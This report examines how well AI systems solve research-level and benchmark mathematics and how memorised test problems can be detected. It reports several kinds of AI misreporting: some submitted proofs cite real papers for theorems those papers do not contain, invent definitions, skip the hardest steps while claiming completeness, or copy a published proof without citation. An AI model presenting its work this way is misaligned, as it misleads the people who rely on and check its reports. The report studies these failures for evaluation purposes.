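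GPT-5, the newest commercial model in the DELTA results, was the only one to have any real success on the medium-level robot problems, and no model solved the hard ones. In the bouncing-ball task with several balls, GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 80% at the basic level to about 10% at the medium level. On other kinds of problems, GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy as numbers became longer, and Qwen3-Next 80B lost accuracy as lists of logical conditions grew.

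## What do results on unpublished and unsolved problems show?

A model cannot recall a proof that nobody has published, so research mathematics avoids the risk of memorized answers that comes with tests built from public problems. In 2026, the best systems solved most of the unpublished problems set by mathematicians, and AI helped prove some of the most famous open conjectures. Many of these proofs apply known techniques to new problems, and a few contain constructions that specialists consider new. The models' success rate is much less certain, because developers rarely publish failed attempts.

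### What an unseen answer rules out

Only the people who wrote an unpublished problem know its solution, and nobody knows the solution to an open problem, so a model that gives a correct proof for either kind cannot have memorised that proof. The model may still have learned the technique from a similar problem.

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished results from their own research. In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band (a strip joined end to end with a half twist) must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For the project's second batch of problems, he replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that change shape in a prescribed way, so the published theorem no longer applied directly. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that three of the four systems solved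 the new problem, all by translating the published proof into the new setting. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who did not know it might need years.

A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). A model that finds such a forgotten solution has done a useful literature search, but this is not evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

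### Three batches of First Proof

The three batches of 2026 had different problems, rules and scoring, so their scores do not measure progress on a fixed test.

In February, the organisers posted the first batch of ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try them. They did not grade the solutions or check how much people had helped the models, so there is no official score. Scientific American described the results as lukewarm. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models. Scientific American later reported that companies' internal systems had done far better than their public models. However, OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. Accounts of a near-total failure therefore apply to the public models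 at most.

In the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, without human help and with a 24-hour limit. Three of the four systems were harnesses, software that calls a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. The contributors had first tried their problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the final ten. This screening makes the batch harder than a random selection of research problems with proofs of similar length.

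Two or three specialists judged each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
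| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, but no single system passed more than six. ProofCouncil lost one problem to server errors, and technical faults corrupted some of Momus's runs.

The problem that all four systems solved used a definition its contributors had just invented. The contributors had spent two or three hours trying to prove that a certain geometric object could always be shrunk to a point before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately. All four systems found one too. The systems could evidently handle an unfamiliar definition when standard tools could settle the question.

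Another problem required a less obvious connection. Several independent events each have probability p, and their weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, for every choice of weights, the events that occur have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. If p = 0.6 and there are two events of equal weight, both must occur for the total to reach 0.6. The probability of that is only 0.36, so 0.6 is ruled out. Similar small cases rule out every other value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

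The smaller values of p are the difficult ones. The contributors found a proof for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by linking these values to a nearly 40-year-old conjecture about sums of numbers. None of the systems found this link. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which included an apparently new proof for p = 2/k, where k is a whole number of at least 6.

ProofCouncil also solved a problem about a heat equation with random noise. It used a known lemma differently than the problem's contributors did and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. ProofCouncil found some of the ideas in the human proof but not the most novel one. These examples suggest that the systems could adapt and combine known tools but often missed an unexpected idea, although ten problems are too few to establish a pattern.

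A later UCLA system, Ansatz, recorded a pass on all ten problems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report this score in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, counting nine full proofs accepted by a model and one partial result. They note that a model's acceptance is not expert validation. The human solutions have been public since June 10, so systems tested on these problems after that date could have had access to them.

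The third batch, in October, raised the page limit for proofs from eight to 12. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and wrong answers could earn negative scores, which gave systems a reason to submit nothing when unsure. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, which now used Astra among other models, solved nine for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). At least one system solved each problem if poor writing and citations are disregarded.

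Jiang and colleagues give the other three scores as 4, 3 and 0. Humanize scored 0, and all of its submissions contained major errors. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists it as a harness running on the open-weight model Kimi K3. Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and scored either 3 or 4, so most of the answers it submitted were correct.

OpenAI's direct entry solved five problems in the second batch and seven in the third. With ten problems in each batch, this difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 21, so it could be due to chance. The third batch may also have been easier. First Proof also reports a gain of two for ProofCouncil, which matches the graded results only if the problem lost to server errors counts as a success.

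### A random sample of conjectures

First Proof's organisers choose problems that already have a fairly short proof. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead sampled conjectures at random from OpenConjecture, their collection from recent mathematics preprints. They used language models to remove statements that were already settled, drew 200 papers, and took one conjecture from each.

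GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 problems with web search and the full paper. Its prompt included a warning that a flawed proof was far worse than an honest report of failure. Two stronger models then tried the remaining problems without web search, but with the earlier attempts in the prompt.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
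| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The three passes produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, which left 75 conjectures unresolved. A new instance of the same model accepted 84% of the proposed solutions, or about 105. No expert checked the solutions, and the model may miss its own mistakes when it reviews them. Jenne and colleagues therefore warn against reading these figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

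Even the correct solutions may be weak evidence of originality. A model classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them, and the rest as standard constructions.

Some counterexamples relied on loose wording. The model offered the trivial group, which has a single element, as a counterexample to one conjecture in number theory. Another response gave a graph with one vertex as a "literal counterexample". The people who posed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases but didn't say so. The models often also listed the extra conditions that would save the conjecture.

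The proofs raise a similar problem, because the filters meant to select open problems let others through. Nine proofs concerned conjectures that mathematicians had already settled in a later preprint, and only three of the nine contained an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost directly from published results.

Five of the six counterexamples from the third pass, however, were non-trivial modifications of known constructions. This may be because GPT-6 Astra Pro was the strongest of the three models, or because it received only the conjectures that two earlier attempts had failed to resolve, which were less likely to have easy counterexamples. Seven of its 11 proofs built on the earlier passes, so it also had useful notes to work from.

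### The theorems of 2026

Routine counterexamples are less likely to settle famous conjectures, because many people have already looked for them. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Counterexamples account for only 21%. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

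One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *The Mathocalypse*, an account of the release, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considered the central construction entirely new.

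The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions also departed from the familiar approach. The problem asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. To extend that result, they had looked for a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The new proof doesn't use such a formula. OMEGA's new-strategy problems test this kind of change in approach on a much smaller scale.

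Other results rely more on existing methods. The Riemann hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on the vertical line with real part 1/2. The location of these zeros determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. One October paper proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, the first bound of its kind. The paper introduces a new sieve (a method for counting numbers such as primes), but describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

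*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20. The proof is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, more than of what the model could have done alone.

Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), gives an unusually specific example of a technique applied to new problems. He had several times replaced a manifold (a curved space) with an object from another field, including recently in a paper with Sabine Braun. The same trick appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. The training data may well have included the trick, but probably not how to use it on either problem. In controlled experiments, smaller models often lacked this ability to combine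 skills.

Judgements about whether a proof is new are less certain than judgements about whether it is correct, because a specialist can compare it with the literature they know but not with everything in the model's training data. Some of the Möbius solutions, for example, followed a paper's argument without citing it. Moshkovitz has long experience with the Unique Games Conjecture, so an overlooked source is less likely there. The best-supported conclusion is that models can apply known methods well beyond their usual setting and have produced at least some new constructions.

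### How many attempts failed?

A proof of a famous theorem shows that success is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such a result an "existence proof" and cites the questions it leaves open as a reason to use a fixed set of problems. To estimate a success rate, researchers need to know how many problems a system tried, who selected them and how much computing each attempt used.

OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented a selection of ten results in August but lacked much of this information. Understanding AI found no good evidence about how many other problems the company had tried, and guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. An OpenAI researcher had mentioned failures on the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A month later, OpenAI published a solution to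 one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. A failure may therefore reflect the model, budget or approach used at the time rather than a lasting limit.

The available counts cover very different sets of problems:

| Set of problems | How people chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 major open problems | Results on 372, about 234 of them full solutions |
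| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open problems picked for interest and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra solved 3% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 open problems | AI systems had solved 3 at the time of the August results |
| OpenConjecture | 200 recent conjectures picked at random | About 105 solutions accepted by a model |
| The most-discussed open problems | The 100 that papers mention most often | 32 resolved in six months |

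In the October figures, the rate was 9% for any result and about 6% for full solutions. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rates probably differ because the problems were selected differently. The October results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, but the result about the zeros came from a separate procedure, so the average doesn't show how much computing the most famous results took. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

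In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 problems, with $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). The same model solved seven of ten First Proof problems at less than $4 per problem. Neither set had published solutions, so memorisation explains little of the difference. Specialists had already found a short proof of every First Proof problem, whereas the Erdős problems were still unsolved in August. The Erdős set is also harder because people and earlier models had already solved other problems, and Bloom chose from those that remained.

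The last row of the table comes from a count djbinder made in early December, which showed more problems resolved in six months than from 1992 to 2025. Because the list depends on mentions in papers, nobody could choose the problems to make the models look good. But the count doesn't include the number of attempts, so a success after thousands of tries counts the same as one after three.

A single success is enough to settle an open problem. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a proof checker can identify. But a user who asks only once has a 99% chance of getting a wrong or unfinished answer. A collection of theorems resembles a pass@k result, which measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds. Because k is large and often unknown, the collection can't be used to calculate how reliable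 a single answer is.

The sources also disagree about whether AI mostly finds counterexamples. Counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 70 to 55 in OpenConjecture, but djbinder found that they made up only a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This could be because famous conjectures have usually survived years of checks on small cases, while a conjecture in a new preprint may be false in a small case that nobody has tried.

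### How research-level attempts fail

Referees for First Proof's second batch rejected 19 of the 39 solutions and asked for major revisions to three. Many of the failed solutions were long, detailed and correct in their routine parts. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions often worked through the easy steps carefully but passed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing only "standard arguments".

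The noisy heat equation problem was to decide whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that it cannot. The conclusion was right, but ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a weaker property that allows exceptions. ChatGPT had identified this property as the key point of its proof. A non-specialist would have struggled to find the error, and a marker who checked only the conclusion would have marked the answer correct.

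Some solutions filled a gap in the argument by citing a real paper that did not support the claim. In the metric geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. For a problem about operator algebras, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that setting.

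In the problem about weighted events, the Moonshot Harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each relied on two lemmas that their cited sources do not seem to contain. Referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle a form of another open conjecture.

Other solutions answered a different question from the one asked. The Moonshot Harness proved a weaker theorem in metric geometry that follows from standard facts. Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. The literal counterexamples in OpenConjecture are a milder case, because they answer the question as written but probably not the one intended. Every step of such a solution can be valid, so checking each step will not expose the mistake unless the checker also compares the conclusion with the original question.

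Missing attribution can make a correct proof look more original than it is. ProofCouncil's Möbius solution followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing it. The organisers would have treated this as plagiarism in human work. They still passed the solution because, under their rules, poor citations could not lower the rating of correct mathematics below "minor revisions". Citations had improved by the third batch, but referees considered them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

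Several rejected solutions were explicitly marked as incomplete. ProofCouncil's attempt at the metric geometry problem contained real progress and a clear note that the main result was not proved. A mathematician could build on that attempt, but would have to check the version with the invented theorem to discover that it contained no progress. Partial progress is also hard to judge. In OpenConjecture, unresolved attempts in the third pass contained a median of eight statements with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues found that they read as if a solution were close. But neither their length nor the number of proved statements predicted whether the next pass would succeed.

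### Will mathematical ability stay uneven?

Litt argued in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that seem no harder to a mathematician. He considered gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, a fair baseline for the hardest problems that models could then solve.

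Later results soon exceeded that baseline. Litt had also said that it would be very surprising if public models produced ten correct solutions in First Proof's first batch. Eight months later, a harness that used only public models solved nine of the ten problems in the third batch. The problems were different, but models had clearly become much more capable since February.

The abilities of AI systems have remained uneven in other ways. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the third-batch problems but cited the literature adequately in fewer than half of its solutions. In the same month that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, GPT-6 Astra failed on three problems that specialists had solved in at most 12 pages, although OpenAI may have used a stronger model or more computing power for the conjecture. An AI system's success on a harder task is still a poor guide to its success on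 an easier one, whereas a mathematician who can prove a famous conjecture would normally also know which papers the proof relies on.

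## How can memorised answers be detected?

The clearest sign that a model has memorised a test problem is that it can finish the problem's text after seeing only part of it. Such tests show that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models had memorised many problems from MATH and other public test sets. Researchers can also search the training data for test problems, compare a model's accuracy on old and new problems, or look for signs of memorisation in the probabilities it gives to a text. These other methods can all miss memorised problems or raise false alarms. An accuracy gap alone is weak evidence, because harder problems, chance and a different prompt format can all produce one.

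### Answers, solutions and habits

One problem in the MATH dataset is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24, so n can be 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24, and the answer is 7. A model might have memorised the answer or the text of a published solution, or learned a habit of counting the exponent's divisors.

Small edits to the problem distinguish these cases. If the number becomes 2³⁶, the correct answer is 8. A model that recalls the old answer or recites the old solution still gives 7, but the habit of counting the exponent's divisors greater than 1 gives 8. If the number becomes 4¹², the correct answer is still 7, because 4¹² equals 2²⁴. The habit gives 5, because 12 has five divisors greater than 1.

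Most contamination tests look for stored text or stored answers. They say little about habits, which method-changing edits are better at exposing.

### Searching for copies

The most direct method is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test problems. This requires access to the data, and Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* that it can miss paraphrases and translations of those problems.

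Other tests require access only to the model. One is to give the model a benchmark's name and see whether it can recreate the questions. Another is to compare the probability the model assigns to the test problems in their published order and in a shuffled order. A model that learned the original file should favour the published order, and difficulty can't explain this preference because the problems are the same in both orders. However, this test will miss a model that saw the problems one at a time on different web pages.

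### Completing truncated problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem, then checked whether each continuation matched the missing text exactly and whether it contained the right answer. When Qwen2.5-7B received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it reproduced the rest of the problem about 2²⁴, solved it and answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question about divisors.

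The table shows results, in per cent, when the models saw 60% of each problem. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The last two sets appeared after the release of Qwen2.5.

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: right answer | Llama 3.1 8B: exact text | Llama 3.1 8B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
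| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The first column is very hard to explain without memorisation. Mathematical skill does not help a model guess the exact wording of a question, and the ability to do so vanished on the newer sets. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to four of the 30 problems whether it saw the whole problem or only 40% of it. Many of its continuations also included a coherent solution, which suggests that the training data contained worked solutions as well as questions.

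The test can wrongly indicate memorisation if the model is shown too much of the problem. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama 3.1 8B completed 10%, although neither could have been trained on them. Many AIME problems end with a standard request, such as to find m + n, which a model can predict.

The completion test can also miss memorised text. Qwen3-14B-Base, a later model that had only been through pretraining, completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text. Qwen3-14B, the version trained further to follow instructions, completed 7.4%. The further training probably changed how the model continues a text more than it erased what the model had stored. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a chat model's training data didn't include the test problems, and most commercial models are available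 only as chat models.

### Comparing old problems with new ones

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI built GSM1k, a set of new grade-school problems that imitate GSM8K, to test models on problems they could not have seen. Some models did clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. The MathArena project instead tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. These problems are harder, but nobody has matched them in difficulty to an older set.

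A large gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks may not be due to memorisation if one benchmark is harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72% of MATH-500 problems when given them in full, but only 7% of those in LiveMathBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 44% to 3% in the same tests. Most of Llama's drop probably reflects harder problems in LiveMathBench, since the version without instruction training could fill in the missing text of very few MATH-500 problems when shown only part of them.

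The two AIME papers are closer in difficulty but too short for a reliable comparison. Over 16 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on the 2024 paper and 6.9% on the 2025 paper. With 30 problems in each, the standard error of this difference could be as large as 8.4 points, so the 11-point gap could be due to chance. When the model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, it did slightly better on the 2025 paper.

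The truncated-problem test is more informative on the same two papers. Given 60% of each problem's text, the model completed six problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If both papers were equally easy to complete, the chance of all six coming from the 2024 paper would be about 1%.

Unpublished research problems come with no matching set of published ones, so they can't show how much memorisation raises a model's score elsewhere.

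### Why random rewards seemed to improve Qwen2.5

In 2025, several researchers found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong, while Llama models gained little. Contamination may also explain this difference.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, random rewards decided by a coin toss, inverted rewards, and rewards for matching a common wrong answer. The random and wrong-answer rewards both raised its accuracy on MATH-500.

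Part of this gain came from the format of the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had never learned to use a chat template, the markers that separate a user's text from the model's. It solved 50.6% of MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. Training with the template mostly restored the accuracy the model already had without it.

Random rewards could strengthen memorised answers because of how the training algorithm handles large changes in probability. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its old one and limits changes of more than 20% in either direction. With random rewards, updates within this range cancel out on average, while the average update outside it pushes the probability back towards the range.

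For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the upward and downward pushes balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never happens and only the upward one remains. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely. If those tokens belong to memorised correct answers, accuracy rises.

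To test this explanation, the researchers needed problems that Qwen2.5 could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with up to 20 operations, using whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. They instead gave a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how close the answer a was to the correct value b:

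reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

On expressions with five or ten operations, training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains with five operations, and these mostly disappeared with ten. Inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the original effect, not Qwen2.5's strength in mathematics. The contamination is well established, but the evidence that it caused the effect is weaker, because the arithmetic set differs from MATH-500 in the type of problem, the reward and the model's confidence. Answer tokens in the ten-step problems typically had a probability near 0.5, so by Wu and colleagues' own account, random rewards should not help, whether or not the model had seen the problems.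 A better control would be new competition problems that the model already solves with high confidence. If random rewards helped there too, confidence would be enough to explain the effect.

The researchers who first reported the result instead proposed that random rewards bring out useful habits from pretraining, such as writing code. The arithmetic experiment does not fully rule this out, because those habits may be less useful for long sums.

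### Statistical tests of membership

A membership test uses a model's token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. Training on a text lowers its loss, but easy or formulaic texts have a low loss even if the model was not trained on them. One refinement uses only the least probable tokens, and another adjusts for how well the text can be compressed.

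Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tests as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A value of 0.5 means the test is no better than guessing.

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make memorisation as easy to detect as possible. They trained each of three models on 200 problems for 10 or 20 passes, far more than usual, and compared those problems with 200 left out of that training. The AUC was still only 0.51 to 0.65. For one model, DeepSeek-Math, it was already about 0.65 before the extra training, so the two sets of problems must have differed in some other way.

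They also asked the models to give the final answer after seeing 40% of a problem, or to answer a full problem without reasoning. These results were too noisy to use because the responses mixed word-for-word recitation with ordinary problem solving, so a negative result from such tests is poor evidence that a model has not memorised a particular problem.

Testing a whole dataset is easier, because weak signals from many problems add up. Zawalski and colleagues developed a method called CoDeC, which works in four steps:

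1. Measure the average log-probability of the tokens in a sample x.
2. Put another sample from the same dataset in front of x and measure it again.
3. Subtract the first value from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat this for the other samples. The score is the percentage for which Δ(x) is negative.

The added sample usually makes x more probable if the model has not seen the dataset, because it shows what the texts are like. If the model was trained on the dataset, the sample adds little and may disrupt its recall of x. On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss.

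A high score does not prove that the test problems themselves were in the training data. After a model was fine-tuned on questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, other MMLU questions it had not seen also received high scores. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat had made it bad at continuing ordinary text.

### Contamination scores for small models

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, applied CoDeC to four small models. For comparison, they used Pythia 1.4B, whose training data predates MATH and GSM8K. They also made GSM8K+, which keeps the GSM8K problems but redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in each prompt. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2. The table shows the scores in per cent.

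| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0 |
| Falcon3 3B | 70.8 | 78.1 | 0 |
| Pythia 1.4B (comparison) | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

Senatorov and colleagues see strong evidence that both benchmarks were partly in the training data of all four models. An untrained model scores about 50% because its Δ values are random, so Qwen3-4B's score of 45.9% does not mean that it had memorised 45.9% of MATH. According to Zawalski and colleagues, nearly all unseen datasets score below 60%, and only scores above 80% are a warning sign in themselves. By that standard, only Falcon3's scores reach the ambiguous range between these thresholds.

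The case against the other models therefore depends on the comparison with Pythia. Zawalski's team recommends such comparisons, preferably with a model of similar size and design, but Pythia is older and smaller. Training on mathematics that merely resembles MATH can also raise the score, so the cause of the differences is uncertain, even though they are far too large to be chance. The truncated-problem test provides better evidence for Qwen3-4B, whose base version completed 21.8% of the MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text and none of those in LiveMathBench.

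The zeros for GSM8K+ are also hard to interpret, because they could come from the operator definitions repeated in every GSM8K+ prompt. Senatorov and colleagues argue that memorisation of the original text must explain the higher GSM8K scores because only the operators changed, but adding the definitions also changed the prompts. A sample placed in front shows the model what these definitions look like, which makes the next set more probable. Zawalski and colleagues found that added labels and formatting can lower scores even for training data, and they advise testing only the text that was certain to appear in training.

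The same study shows that a model can score near zero on final answers and still plan many of the calculations correctly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write a plan of the calculation and then an answer. When a program carried out the plans with the new operators, the results were right for 44.3% of the GSM8K+ problems. Only 0.2% of the model's own answers were right, but 42.0% matched the original GSM8K answers.

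The researchers conclude that the model recalled memorised answers. But the model could instead have ignored the new definitions and calculated normally, which gives the original answer whenever the plan is right. The similarity between 44.3% and 42.0% fits this explanation well. Changing the numbers in the stories would show which explanation is right. A model that calculates normally would give the ordinary answer to the new numbers, while a model that recalls answers would still give the old one.

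### Which training documents affect an answer?

Another approach is to look for the training documents that contributed to a model's output. In principle, one could remove a document, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions.

Suppose training gives one document x slightly more weight. The model's parameters θ would shift a little, and the probability of a given output would shift with them. The estimated influence of x on a measure f of the output is

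I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here ∇L(x, θ) describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇f(θ) describes how the output measure changes with each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how parameters jointly affect the loss. For a model with billions of parameters, H is too large to compute and has to be approximated.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions were simple ones on two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, and linear equations.

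For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Another limit of searching for copies is therefore that finding an answer in the training data doesn't show that the model used it.

Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others of the same type with different numbers. Many of these documents showed a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding a slope. Individual documents also had less influence on these answers than on answers to factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers.

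This is good evidence against answer recall on easy, routine tasks. The researchers chose tasks that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the results may not apply to competition problems with a single well-known solution. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data. And a model that draws on documents about a procedure can still apply it where it doesn't fit.

Experiments that control the training data can test the value of procedures more directly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on text generated by simple algorithms improved particular algorithmic skills. "Procedural" means something different there, because the data are the output of algorithms rather than explanations of how to solve a problem. The result fits the findings from Cohere's models but does not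 confirm them.

### Stored facts and supplied text

Memory can affect reasoning even when a prompt contains everything the model needs. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They made ten fictitious versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the versions coherent, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order. The numbers also stayed fairly close to the originals.

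All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions when the question required reasoning and the answer had changed, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. All the drops were statistically significant. Across all question types, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by 78%.

Recall of the real answer explains very few of these errors. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious articles matched the answer for the real article. Tighidet and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Memory may help with the real articles by supplying a fact that the model misread, but be unavailable for the fictitious ones. The model would then do worse on the fictitious articles without repeating answers from the real ones.

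The gap also appears on questions that only require finding a changed fact in the text. GPT-OSS 120B lost 7.8 points on these and 8.0 points on reasoning questions, so much of its difficulty may lie in reading unfamiliar names and numbers. Reasoning seems to have mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lost 7.8 points on reasoning questions and 3.1 on fact-finding ones.

Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the names and numbers, and it partly recovered when they replaced all of them. A mixture of real and invented facts may conflict with what a model has memorised, whereas a fully invented article is less likely to. A user who changes one figure in a familiar document could therefore get less reliable answers than one who supplies an entirely new document.

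### When does an accuracy gap support memorisation?

The main rival explanation is difficulty, and a second model can help rule it out. The second model should have similar skill and be unlikely to have seen the old problems. The useful quantity is then the difference between two gaps:

(old − new) for the suspected model − (old − new) for the comparison model

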